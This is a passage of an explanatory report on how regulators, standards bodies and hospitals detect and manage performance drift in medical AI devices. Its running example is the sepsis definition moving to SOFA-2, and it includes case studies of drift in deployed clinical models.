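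In *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, the MHRA describes surveillance as particularly important for AI because it can reveal drift, or poor performance in some groups of patients, that was not fully evident before release. The AI Airlock is the agency's programme for trying out its rules on real products. The report covers a February 2026 meeting of regulators, clinicians, academics and companies, and the agency states that the report is not its policy.

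Data protection law adds a duty that applies to any AI system that processes personal data, which could matter for tools that fall outside device law. As Rotalinti and colleagues explain, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, expects organisations to maintain a system's statistical accuracy after release. It warns that drift can lead to unjustified harm if nobody monitors and adjusts the system, and that this may make the use of personal data unfair. A hospital might struggle to meet that standard if it knew its doctors had adopted a new definition but kept using scores based on the old one without telling the doctors.

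### British plans for PCCPs

British device law does not yet formally provide for PCCPs. The MHRA supports them and has agreed five guiding principles with the FDA and Health Canada, which it published as *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. The workshop report describes the agency's current guidance as high-level and not yet in practical use.

At the workshop, participants tested a draft MHRA flowchart for deciding whether a change to an AI device is significant. Its three stages cover whether the intended purpose has changed, what has changed in the product and model, and the impact of those changes. Participants felt that significance depends on the clinical setting and how people use the device, as well as on the technical change itself. They thought PCCPs should not cover changes that alter the intended purpose, raise the device's risk class,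 or have effects the manufacturer cannot monitor.

The workshop considered changes outside the product, though not specifically a revised disease definition. For example, a hospital might connect a tool to a different records system and get different results from an unchanged model. Participants thought such cases probably fall outside a PCCP and belong to surveillance or local governance. On that reasoning, the MHRA would treat the arrival of SOFA-2 as a surveillance matter, but a manufacturer could include planned retraining for SOFA-2 in a PCCP.

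The link between surveillance and predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) is unsettled. Participants wanted to know whether a manufacturer could make a planned update without a new submission when surveillance results crossed an agreed threshold. That would suit a change of clinical definition well, since the hospital's new diagnoses could provide evidence for the update and the plan could set out how to make it. But the MHRA report notes that PCCPs are not generally meant as a response to device failures, so a manufacturer would need to know whether a model that no longer matches medical practice counts as failing.

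Eye2Gene, one of the products discussed, is still a research tool. It analyses retinal scans together with genetic data to help identify inherited retinal diseases. Its reference standard, the knowledge needed to judge its answers, changes as researchers link new genes to these diseases. The diseases are rare, and the genetic test results that could confirm an answer may take a long time to arrive.

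Participants agreed that a fixed set of test cases would become less representative as Eye2Gene expanded to cover more genes. They also noted that updating the set could raise regulatory questions, because it might change the agreed reference point for judging performance. A manufacturer that relabels its test patients under SOFA-2 faces the same problem. Testing on both the old and the updated set would help in either case. Participants asked the MHRA for guidance on what makes a suitable benchmark and how often manufacturers should use it.

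They also pointed out that several updates might each be too minor to need reassessment but together alter the device's risks. The same could happen with definitions if a manufacturer changed one part of a score at a time. Comparing each update with the original release, as the FDA recommends, would help guard against this.

British policy may change further. In September 2026, an independent commission set up by the MHRA published its recommendations after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the commission wants continuous monitoring of AI devices in use, public access to safety information about specific devices, and stronger enforcement powers for the agency. It also recommends staged authorisation, in which a new model is first used under close supervision and receives fuller authorisation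 once evidence shows that it is safe and performs well.

The government and the MHRA have promised a formal response. Jennifer Dixon, head of the commission's research partner, the Health Foundation, said the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale now needed. Relabelling patients after a change of definition would add to that work.

In March, the MHRA presented predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, according to the commission's *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting* (2026). In October, US and British officials were still discussing how to develop rules better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

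### The MHRA expert group's method

The most detailed British advice on judging drift comes from the expert group that the MHRA hosted. Rotalinti and colleagues published the group's consensus as a review article in *BMJ Digital Health & AI* in April 2026. Several of them work at the MHRA, but the article is not official guidance and manufacturers do not have to follow it. The group proposes rating drift by its speed, size, cause and impact. The table applies this method to a hospital that replaces the original SOFA score with SOFA-2.

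| Feature | What the group considers | A switch to SOFA-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Whether the change took days or weeks, or perhaps five to ten years, and whether performance rose or fell | Sudden if the hospital changes its software, gradual if each doctor decides when to switch |
| Size | The change in accuracy or calibration, or the number of patients whose care would differ | About 10% of patients with suspected infection changed status in Zhu and colleagues' study |
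| Cause | Changes in population, practice, measurement or labelling | A published revision of the score |
| Impact | Harm to patients, legal duties, data protection, fairness and workload | Uncertain, since the patients added and removed had similar death rates |

The manufacturer sets thresholds for warning and action in advance, based on the tool's use. A screening tool may tolerate more false alarms, while a small rise in missed cases can be dangerous in a triage tool. The group also recommends that manufacturers investigate unexpected improvements, which is useful because a new clinical definition can raise one measure while lowering another.

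The group would rate a sudden, large drift caused by a new policy or clinical guideline as medium-high or high risk, and thinks it would probably trigger a model update. If it affected a diagnostic or triage system, the manufacturer might also have to suspend the system temporarily, investigate urgently or notify the authorities. For a slow drift caused by demographic change, closer monitoring and a planned recalibration may be enough while performance stays within its limits.

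This is clearer about new guidelines than anything in the EU or British device rules. But a new guideline may affect the data slowly. If doctors adopt a new definition over several years, the monitoring data will drift gradually and may stay below the action threshold for a long time. A manufacturer would avoid this delay by rating the change when the guideline is published, instead of waiting for it to appear in the data.

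How a manufacturer measures the size of drift also matters. The sepsis simulations suggest that a manufacturer using AUC might find almost no drift after a change of definition. The number of patients whose care would differ is a better measure for this purpose, and the group lists it as an example, but the manufacturer needs patients labelled under both definitions to calculate it.

The group recommends a set order of checks for finding the cause of a drift. The clinician or manufacturer first looks for a fall in performance, then for changes in the population or measurement quality, and finally examines labelling practices and definitions. The order is meant to identify likely causes rather than prove one. A model can also change the data used to judge it. For example, a sepsis alert may prompt earlier treatment, which alters the patient's condition, the tests that doctors order and the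 link between the two.

For definition shifts, checking performance before the definition is the wrong order. If the manufacturer still uses the old labels, the first check will show no fall in performance, and the process may stop before anyone looks at the definition. Reading a new guideline also takes much less work than analysing thousands of patient records. It would be better to ask first whether the diagnostic criteria have changed since the last check and, if they have, to relabel a sample of patients before measuring performance.

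### The IMDRF's draft on the AI life cycle

The IMDRF has no power over manufacturers, but its texts can influence national rules. Officials from the FDA and the MHRA chair its AI working group, whose members include the European Commission and manufacturers such as Siemens Healthineers, according to IMDRF's *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-enabled* page. In April 2026 the group issued a draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (N93).

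N93 was still a draft at the end of the summer. IMDRF (2026) took comments on it from 11 April to 11 July and promised to consider them before finalising the text. In late August the working group's page still listed the framework as a current work item, and in early September the newest technical document on the IMDRF website was a paper on PCCPs.

In the draft's passage on drift, the IMDRF attributes declining performance to changes in the inputs, the population or the context of use, or to biases that build up gradually. Context of use includes how clinicians behave and manage patients, so it could be read broadly to cover new diagnostic criteria. But the passage doesn't mention the reference standard, so a manufacturer is more likely to think of new equipment or different patients.

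The closest match in the draft is a listed risk, the mismatch between a model's data and current medical standards. This describes the sepsis problem well, but the draft's monitoring advice has no step in which the manufacturer compares its reference standard with current criteria. A manufacturer could therefore include the risk in its risk file without making anyone responsible for checking it after release.

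The reason may lie in how the draft uses the IMDRF's earlier principles. IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) sets out ten principles. The fifth is that reference standards should be "fit-for-purpose". A manufacturer should document why it chose a standard, understand the standard's limitations, and base the choice on broad consensus where there is one. The IMDRF does not say when the manufacturer should revisit the choice. Principle 10 covers monitoring deployed models and the risks of retraining, including dataset drift, but does not mention reference standards.

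An appendix to N93 links each stage of a device's life to the relevant principles. It links principle 5 to planning, data collection and testing, but lists only principle 10 for monitoring and for evaluation in actual use. A manufacturer that followed the appendix would examine its reference standard before release but would not be prompted to examine it again afterwards.

The IMDRF's main text is somewhat better, because its advice on data collection, including matching the data to the reference standard, also applies to data gathered after release. Readers would be much less likely to miss this if the IMDRF added principle 5 to the two monitoring stages in the appendix.

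The draft also suggests logging the model's inputs, outputs and version, where local law allows. A manufacturer that did notice a new definition could use those logs and the patients' records to apply the new criteria to past cases and see which of the model's answers had become wrong. The draft suggests looking further, too, when doctors often override a model that seems to be performing as expected. Such overrides could be an early sign that the doctors have adopted a different definition.

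Under the IMDRF draft, a manufacturer that finds drift may return to planning, go straight to testing, and then change the printed labelling instead of retraining the model. This route would suit a model that still performs acceptably under new criteria. However, the draft's list of labelling elements does not specifically include the reference standard, so a hospital might not learn which definition the manufacturer used. The FDA's draft guidance is better on this point.

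Manufacturers are legally responsible for monitoring, but the draft acknowledges that they may depend on the deploying site for much of the data. It advises manufacturers to consider how to share the work and how to explain the arrangement to users. The draft does not suggest that hospitals report new diagnostic criteria to the manufacturer, but it allows for retraining on a hospital's own data to match "site-specific criteria", with regulatory approval where necessary.

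### The IMDRF's paper on planned changes

The IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), now final, describes much the same three-part plan as the FDA and also requires all changes to stay within the device's original intended use. The IMDRF warns that some jurisdictions may not accept such plans, and that those that do may disagree about which changes need approval in the first place. A manufacturer might therefore be able to release a SOFA-2 version under a plan in the US but have to seek approval for the same version in Europe.

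The IMDRF lists the use of new clinical evidence as a benefit of PCCPs, but does not discuss changes to the reference standard. It expects an updated device to meet the acceptance criteria in the plan and still meet the performance requirements of the authorised version. After a change of clinical definition, these requirements raise the same problem as the pass marks in an FDA plan, and the IMDRF does not explain whether the manufacturer should test against the old labels or the new ones.

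A manufacturer could revise its plan once the new criteria are public. The IMDRF expects revisions to an authorised plan to usually need a new authorisation, though some jurisdictions may allow minor revisions without one. Changing the reference standard is unlikely to count as minor, because it affects both the training data and the test of whether an update has succeeded.

### Comparison of jurisdictions

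| Jurisdiction or body | Who must monitor | Can planned changes be authorised in advance? | Are definition shifts named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Manufacturer, but a performance monitoring plan is binding only for some devices | Yes, through a PCCP | Not in the draft guidance's list of causes; the FDA's 2025 request for comments mentions changed clinical guidelines |
| EU, device law | Manufacturer | No PCCP yet; the Commission has proposed one | No, but the duty to follow the state of the art should cover them |
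| EU, AI Act (devices from 2 August 2028) | Manufacturer as provider; hospitals monitor use | Yes, if planned at the initial assessment, but device law still applies | No |
| Great Britain | Manufacturer | Not yet formally | Not in the regulations; the MHRA-hosted expert group names them |
| IMDRF (not binding) | Manufacturer, with data from the deploying site | Yes, where the jurisdiction accepts PCCPs | Not under drift; the N93 draft lists a mismatch with current medical standards as a risk |

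## What do technical standards and hospital assurance schemes add?

Device law requires manufacturers to monitor their products, and technical standards set out how to organise and document that work. Manufacturers that follow the usual standards have several chances to notice a new clinical definition, but they mostly have to recognise it as an example of something broader, such as a change in the state of the art. Hospital assurance schemes matter because hospitals are often the first to use a new definition.

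Take a company whose sepsis model learned from Sepsis-3 labels based on the original SOFA score, and a hospital that switches to SOFA-2.

| Standard | Where someone should notice the switch | Record it leaves | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971, risk management | Review of information gathered after release | Risk management file | Voluntary, but a usual way to meet legal duties on risk |
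| IEC 62304, software life cycle | Analysis of feedback from users | Problem report, plus a change request if the software is to change | Voluntary, with a similar role |
| ISO 13485, quality management | Review of feedback, or of a design change if the company retrains | Complaint records and design file | Binding in the US through Part 820; a usual route to compliance in the EU and Britain |
| ISO/IEC 5259-4, data quality | Check of existing labels before the company reuses them | Labelling instructions and results of quality checks | Voluntary and not specific to medicine |

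### Risk management under ISO 14971

The current edition of the risk standard is ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), which ISO confirmed without changes in March 2025. *Production, post-production and the new ISO 14971*, from the British standards body BSI, divides the manufacturer's work after release into four steps: setting up a system for gathering information, actively collecting it, reviewing it for relevance to safety, and acting on the findings.

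The paper that introduced SOFA-2 would enter at the second step, as scientific literature, but could be overlooked at the third, the review. ISO's companion guidance, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023), suggests questions for the review, including whether the device still delivers the expected benefits and whether the "generally acknowledged state of the art" has changed. If the state of the art has changed, the company must take further action.

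The company could still reasonably answer "not yet" for SOFA-2. If it records that answer and its reasons in the risk management file, an auditor can later ask whether they still hold.

The guidance also notes that the balance between benefit and risk can shift when only the benefits change. Broadening the definition of a disease can reduce the benefit of a locked model, because the model then helps a smaller share of the patients who count as having the disease.

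However, the examples don't include revised diagnostic criteria. BSI's examples of a changed state of the art are new standards, alternative devices and alternative therapies, and the companion guidance similarly discusses other ways to treat or diagnose the condition. An employee could follow these examples by searching only for competing products, and would then miss SOFA-2. The guidance lists a clinical expert among the people a manufacturer may need for this work, who would be the natural person to ask each year whether doctors still define the disease the same way.

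Under the guidance, a company that finds a problem in devices already in use should consider warning users before it has developed a full remedy. This suits definition shifts particularly well, because the company could tell hospitals that the model's sepsis labels predate SOFA-2 long before it had relabelled its test patients.

### The machine-learning guides

Since 2023 manufacturers have also had a guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards body, calls it TIR34971, and the British edition is BSI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023). The guide adds no requirements to ISO 14971. According to AAMI (2023), the FDA had recognised the 2022 report on which the guide is based as appropriate for meeting US device requirements.

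In June 2026, ISO published its own guide, ISO/TS 24971-2, which builds on the AAMI guide, as the certification body NSF explains in *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026). The ISO guide doesn't apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI, according to ISO (2026).

The specification's final draft, ISO's *Medical devices* (August 2025), advises a manufacturer to decide in its risk management plan whether safety depends on monitoring or retraining the model. If it does, the plan should state what data the manufacturer will collect, what will trigger retraining, how often it will check those triggers, and how it can return to an earlier version of the model.

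The draft defines drift as "slow and unintended changes over time" in a device's performance. This describes a definition shift poorly, because a committee makes the shift on purpose and a hospital may adopt it overnight. The draft's example of a monitoring method is periodic testing with new test data, which would again need labels under the new criteria. Its advice that the people managing risk should know "what the data actually mean in clinical practice" is more useful.

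ISO also separates retraining, which recalculates the model's parameters with new data, from what it calls concept improvement. In concept improvement, the manufacturer revisits the ideas behind the model, including the acceptance criteria, and repeats most of the development work. A new definition of sepsis usually belongs under concept improvement, because the acceptance criteria depend on the labels. A manufacturer that only retrains its model in response to SOFA-2 risks mixing old and new labels, which worked badly in Rahmani and colleagues' simulation.

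Returning to an earlier version can also return the hospital to an old clinical definition. This would happen if the company released a model trained on SOFA-2, found a software fault and restored the previous release. To prevent confusion, the plan should list the definition each version uses.

NSF reports that the published specification expects manufacturers to track versions of the device, the model, the training data and the test data. These records would show a change of definition if relabelling the same patients counted as a new version of the data. NSF criticises the specification for mentioning drift thresholds and label reliability without explaining how to set the thresholds or measure the reliability. It also notes that the specification assumes a definable "ground truth". Sepsis has no gold standard, so a company working on sepsis can satisfy this assumption only by stating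 which agreed definition it treats as the truth.

### Software, quality and data standards

The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Medical device software* (2006, amended 2015), known as IEC 62304, sets out separate processes for maintenance, configuration management and problem resolution. A complaint that the model misses patients with sepsis would start in the maintenance process, where the manufacturer analyses feedback and writes a problem report if it finds a possible problem.

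Under the standard, a problem report can cover behaviour that a user believes to be unsafe or unsuitable for the intended use, as well as behaviour that departs from the specification. A doctor's complaint about SOFA-2 therefore qualifies even if the software is working as designed. The manufacturer may reject the report as a misunderstanding, but the standard also requires manufacturers to analyse problem reports for trends. This gives some protection, because similar complaints from several hospitals after the same date should look less like misunderstandings.

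Configuration management, which records exactly what each release contains, could help even more. Manufacturers usually record pieces of software. If they also recorded the labelling criteria and the list of diagnosis codes, replacing either would require a change request and an approval.

The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, reported in July 2026 that a second edition of IEC 62304 might not appear until 2029. The planned edition would cover health software in general. Suppliers of risk scores that fall outside the device rules could therefore follow its maintenance process, though the standard itself would not require them to.

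ISO 13485 connects these processes through its clauses on feedback and design changes. The companion guidance to ISO 14971 says that departments that collect and review information separately must coordinate. In a large company, the clinical team may well know about SOFA-2 for months before anyone tells the engineers who schedule retraining.

ISO/IEC 5259-4, published in 2024, deals most directly with labels. It describes how an organisation can manage the quality of machine-learning data, including how people label training data. A reviewer can see that old labels no longer suit a SOFA-2 model if a company's data requirements specify "Sepsis-3, original SOFA score". If the requirements specify only "sepsis", the same labels can pass every check for completeness and consistency.

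### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated context. Whoever writes one breaks the overall claim into smaller claims, attaches evidence to each, and records the context and assumptions on which the argument depends.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the University of York's method for assuring machine learning in fields including healthcare, cars and manufacturing. Developers work through six stages: setting the scope, deriving safety requirements for the model, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage they fill in a template argument.

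AMLAS addresses a weakness in older approaches. *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) points out that regulators designed their frameworks for software that mostly follows written rules, whereas a machine-learning model learns its behaviour from data. The review was a joint project of York, two health technology companies and NHS Digital, then the technology body of the English health service. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* adds points for developers of medical systems to consider alongside AMLAS.

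A developer could write the sepsis definition into such an argument as follows. The figures are invented.

| Part of the argument | Entry for the sepsis model |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model is safe to use as an early warning in this hospital's emergency department |
| Safety requirement | It flags at least 90% of patients with sepsis |
| Context | "Sepsis" means Sepsis-3, scored with the original SOFA |
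| Assumption | The hospital's doctors diagnose sepsis by the same criteria |
| Evidence | The model flagged 92% of the test patients with sepsis |

When the hospital adopts SOFA-2, the assumption becomes false. The 92% is still an accurate test result, but it no longer supports the claim. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the old labels capture only 87% of SOFA-2 cases, so the developer cannot assume that the 90% requirement is still met.

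The developer can sometimes reopen the argument without retraining the model. The developer would first check whether 90% is still the right requirement for the new group of patients, then relabel the test data and repeat the verification. If the model passes, the developer can keep its parameters and update only the argument. If it fails, the developer has to return to training or narrow the claim.

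Writing down an assumption does not make it true, and the developer cannot check remotely that "the hospital's doctors use the same criteria". The argument should therefore include the name of a person at the hospital who will confirm the assumption, and when they will do so. AMLAS is voluntary, and because it serves so many industries, developers must decide for themselves whether to treat a diagnostic definition as an assumption.

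### What schemes ask of hospitals

The English health service has a binding scheme that can supply this link. *What is AMLAS?*, a note by the consultancy 8fold Governance, explains that clinical risk management in the UK has for years been based on two standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 to the organisations that use them, and both are mandatory for the NHS in England. Each requires a hazard log, a written safety case and a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician.

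DCB0129 and DCB0160 apply to health IT in general, so they can cover a risk score that falls outside device law. They were not written for machine learning, and they cover a revised guideline or label only if someone recognises it as a hazard. But the two safety cases complement each other well. The manufacturer can state in its DCB0129 case that it tested the model against the original SOFA score, and the hospital can confirm in its DCB0160 case that its doctors use that score. A later switch to SOFA-2 would then contradict a signed statement in the hospital's file, and the safety officer would have good reason to correct it.

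American hospitals have no comparable national duty. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, issued voluntary joint guidance on the responsible use of AI. It advises hospitals to set up governance for AI tools, ask suppliers how they tested them, monitor the tools in use in proportion to their risk, and share reports of safety events confidentially. The monitoring advice is general, so a hospital would have to add its own check for new diagnostic criteria. The best time to arrange this is probably at purchase, when the hospital can require the supplier to disclose the clinical definition used for the labels and to announce any change to it.

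The American College of Radiology's programme, ARCH-AI, is also voluntary but more specialised. Since 2024 it has recognised imaging departments that keep an inventory of their AI tools, test them locally before use and monitor them afterwards. The college's registry, Assess-AI, collects the tools' results from participating sites and information from the radiologists' reports.

This comparison could reveal a definition shift that a check of the images would miss. If radiologists adopt new criteria for a finding, their reports will start to differ from the output of a tool trained on the old criteria, even though the images look the same. The difference alone doesn't show whether the tool or the radiologists changed, so the registry would also need the date when each department adopted the new criteria. Radiologists who see the tool's output before writing their reports may defer to it, which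 would hide some of the change.

### The gap between manufacturer and site

The manufacturer has most of the legal duty to monitor a device, but the hospital has the outcome data and is the first to know when a definition changes locally, so neither can monitor the device alone. For example, the manufacturer can read the SOFA-2 paper on the day it appears, but can't tell which of its customers have switched to the new score. A hospital that has switched may not know which score the manufacturer used for its labels.

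Communication can also fail within the hospital. A sepsis committee might approve SOFA-2 without telling the group that oversees AI, because nobody thinks of a change to a scoring system as a software change. The company that updates the score in the electronic record may not be the one that made the model. All of them could follow their own procedures correctly while the model kept using the original score.

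A contract could close much of the gap by requiring the hospital to tell the manufacturer before it adopts new criteria, and the manufacturer to reply by a fixed date with the definition it used and any results under the new one. It should also specify who relabels patients if there are no such results, and who pays. The manufacturer is better placed to start the process when an international committee publishes a revision, since one analysis can serve all its customers, but the hospital has to start it when the rule is purely local.

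Hospitals can often find problems that would not show up in a manufacturer's test data. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes an intensive care unit in Bern where doctors complained of frequent alarms just after patients arrived. The hospital's logs showed that 16.5% of a warning system's alarms came in the first hour after admission, and the team stopped sending those alarms to doctors. This problem was about the timing of alarms, but doctors' complaints and local records could together also expose a model that applies outdated criteria.

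### A versioned record of definitions

The log used in Bern follows a protocol called MedLog, which Noori and colleagues propose as a common standard for medical AI. A hospital creates one record each time a model runs. Each record has nine fields: a header (the time and identifiers), the model and its version, the user, the patient or other target, the inputs, the internal workings, the outputs, the outcomes, and any feedback. The hospital can add outcomes weeks later, once they are known. The model field points to documents about the training data or, if there are none, gives the version of those data.

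None of MedLog's nine fields is for the clinical definition used. An outcome field could therefore contain "sepsis" for two patients whom doctors had diagnosed using different criteria. One of the four MedLog trials logged automated reporting on the quality of sepsis care, which depends directly on the criteria in force.

A hospital could fill this gap with a short, separate record of definitions. The example below uses invented dates and results and is not part of MedLog.

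| Item | Definition 1 | Definition 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Sepsis-3 with the original SOFA score | Sepsis-3 with SOFA-2 |
| Code lists | Antibiotics and cultures that count as suspected infection, list A | List A plus two new antibiotics |
| In force at the hospital | Until 28 February 2027 | From 1 March 2027 |
| Approved by | Sepsis committee | Sepsis committee |
| Model version in use | 3.1 | 3.1 |
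| Definition behind the model's labels | Definition 1 | Definition 1 |
| Latest sensitivity | 82% | 77%, from 400 relabelled patients |

The last column shows that the hospital has used Definition 2 since March with a model built on Definition 1. If the hospital also logged the definition number with each outcome, an analyst could separate the patients judged before and after the switch instead of averaging them. The code lists need their own entry because a change to them can alter who counts as a case even when the written criteria stay the same.

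The hospital should keep old rows when it adds new ones. It will need the old rows to explain why a patient received a particular score in 2026, and to test a retrained model under both definitions. It should also keep the underlying measurements, since a list of past diagnoses is not enough to apply SOFA-2 to earlier patients.

Such a record would take little work to keep, because definitions change far less often than patients arrive. But it depends on someone announcing the change. If doctors gradually order fewer cultures, as they did in the Boston hospital that Yang and colleagues studied, the group of patients who count as having sepsis can change without any committee decision to enter in the table.

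## How have models performed when hospital data changed?

Many hospital models have kept ranking patients well for years after training. But the number of patients they flag, or the share of flags that are correct, has sometimes changed a great deal in that time. The causes were mostly ordinary, such as a software update, a new test kit or a fall in hospital admissions.

### New software and new test kits

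In Scotland, a software update on mammography machines roughly tripled the share of women whom an AI system would have recalled for further tests. Researchers in Aberdeen were evaluating the system, Mia, on 55,916 past screening examinations from 2016 to 2019. Mia is a commercial product with European approval that scores each set of breast images from 0 to 1. Staff from Mia's manufacturer helped to write the study, but university data scientists analysed the data in a secure system that the company could not access. Rotalinti and colleagues use the case to illustrate a change in measurement method.

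The first problem was that nobody had evaluated Mia on images from this model of machine before. At the cut-off preset by Mia's manufacturer, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, whereas the screening service had recalled 5.0%. The manufacturer used 16,204 local examinations to set a higher cut-off. The researchers then plotted Mia's recall rate month by month and found that it jumped on four of the five machines. The image files showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's software from version 1.7 to version 1.8.

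| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's monthly recall rate | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First human reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |
| Cut-off the manufacturer then set | 0.27 | 0.43 |

This is strong evidence that the upgrade was the cause, because engineers upgraded the machines at different times, and the fifth machine kept the old software throughout. A change in the women attending, or in the season, would probably have affected all the machines at once.

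With a separate cut-off for each software version, Mia's recall rate fell to 13.0%, compared with 5.4% for the first human reader, and its sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 86.1%. Setting the second cut-off was difficult because few cancers had been found since the upgrade, and the manufacturer needed 35 extra cancer cases from one machine. A clinic using such a system could face the same shortage when it needed a new cut-off.

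Mia's AUC was 0.95 for the whole period, which included images from both software versions, so that figure alone would not have revealed the problem. In this retrospective evaluation, researchers ran Mia on old records, and no woman was recalled because of it. The results therefore show what Mia would have flagged, but not how radiologists would have responded. They might have noticed the jump within days, or they might have recalled more women.

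The human readers' steady results don't guarantee that they would notice every such change, because people and models can react to different features of an image. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) found that compressing the breast with more force lowered the radiologists' specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly cleared) but had no measurable effect on the AI's.

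A change of laboratory kit in Israel did much less harm. Clalit Health Services uses a model with 48 inputs to predict which patients with chronic illness will need a hospital stay within a year, so that nurses can contact those at highest risk first. In March 2023, Clalit switched to a new kit for measuring lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that leaks from damaged tissue. Noori and colleagues report that Clalit's monitoring of the model's inputs detected a shift in LDH values by mid-2023. The model uses each patient's most recent result, so the shift grew gradually as more patients were tested with the new kit.

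The team ran the model on records from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months, the predicted risk differed by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than one point for about 1%. The effect was small because LDH carried little weight in the model. The same shift in a more important input could have changed which patients the nurses called first.

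The simulation compares two sets of scores with each other, not with patient outcomes, so it cannot show whether accuracy fell. Several of the paper's authors work for Clalit, and the paper argues for wider logging of medical AI, so they had reason to choose a case in which monitoring worked. The case is still useful because it had a clear cause and a small effect. A hospital that changes a kit and notices no effect on its models is unlikely to publish a paper about it, so published single-site reports probably make drift look worse than it usually is.

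### Rising alerts and falling event rates

Alerts can also increase without a single event to explain the rise. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) reports on models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, a community hospital (M) and one specialising in heart disease and diabetes (H). Dedalus, a health software company, built a separate model for each condition at each hospital using older records, then tested it on later ones. No model's AUC changed significantly from year to year, but at hospital M all three models flagged more and more patients, a trend clearest in the sepsis model.

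| Sepsis model | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital M: patients with sepsis | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Hospital M: patients flagged | 11.9% | 13.1% | 14.7% | 17.2% |
| Hospital M: AUC | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Hospital H: patients flagged | not tested | 12.8% | 12.5% | 12.8% |

Sepsis was as common at hospital M in 2021 as in 2018, but the model flagged 45% more patients. Even if it had caught every case in both years, its PPV would have fallen from 14% to under 10%. The rise in alerts began before the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers think it probably happened because staff were recording more observations for each patient, which gave the model more data from which to infer risk. That can't fully explain the rise, because records also grew at hospital H, where the alert rate stayed level.

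The researchers conclude that the models remained just as useful, because their "net benefit" did not change significantly. This measure gives credit for true positives and subtracts a penalty for false ones:

Net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × p / (1 − p)

N is the number of patients and p is the risk at which a doctor would act. The sepsis model at hospital M flagged patients at a risk of about 2.7%. At that risk, 36 false alarms count in the formula as no worse than one missed case. Even if all 53 extra alerts per 1,000 patients were false, they would count about as much as one or two missed cases. That weighting may be fair for sepsis, which can kill quickly, but nurses would still have had 45% more alerts to answer.

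Calibration also shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury. The researchers suspect this is because the sepsis and delirium labels came from discharge diagnosis codes, which depend on coding policy, while the kidney injury labels came from fixed criteria based on laboratory values. They did not test this explanation directly, but they did rule out differences in patient numbers or disease rate, because calibration for kidney injury stayed stable when they reduced either one in the data. If they are right about the codes, part of the change was a definition shift.

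The researchers excluded all admissions to Hospital H before 2017 because it had recorded much less delirium before staff made a major effort to recognise it. This was sensible for training, but a model released in 2016 would have had to cope with the resulting rise in recorded delirium. Dedalus employees carried out much of the work, so the company was in effect assessing its own models. However, the researchers published the rising alert rates, which makes the stable AUCs easier to believe.

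In the US Veterans Health Administration, a risk score became less reliable even though the number of patients it flagged hardly changed. The score ranks more than five million veterans by their estimated chance of entering hospital or dying within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, counted the top tenth as high-risk. The share of these patients who did enter hospital or die within 90 days (the positive predictive value, or PPV) fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores, which meant an estimated 18,288 more false positives. Overall accuracy and AUC stayed stable.

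Most of the fall in PPV came from target drift, because the outcome became less common. The share of veterans who died or entered hospital within 90 days dropped from 3.8% to 3.0%, but the score still flagged a tenth of all veterans. Even if it had caught the same share of these events in 2020 as in 2016, PPV would have fallen to about 14.4%. Nineteen inputs had also shifted, most of them related to health care use, laboratory results or vital signs. Rebuilding the model without the suspected inputs did not reduce the drift.

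Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift from 2016 to 2018 and linked the later decline mainly to the pandemic. But the largest fall in a single year, from 18.4% to 15.7%, came between the 2018 and 2019 scores. They took the 2019 scores in December and counted outcomes until March 2020. The pandemic had disrupted American hospitals for only the last few weeks of that period, so something else probably contributed to the fall.

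The health administration also used the score to track the share of high-risk veterans who received palliative care, which stayed between 2.6% and 2.9% from 2018 to 2020. But among those who received it, the proportion of false positives rose from 61% to 69%. Some of the false positives may still have needed the care, because a person can be seriously ill without dying or entering hospital within 90 days.

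This study is far larger than the others, with 27.8 million observations, but like them it is a re-run, in which the researchers recalculated every score with the original formula. The health administration introduced this version of the score in January 2019, so almost all the stable years came before clinicians could act on it.

### Data that stop arriving

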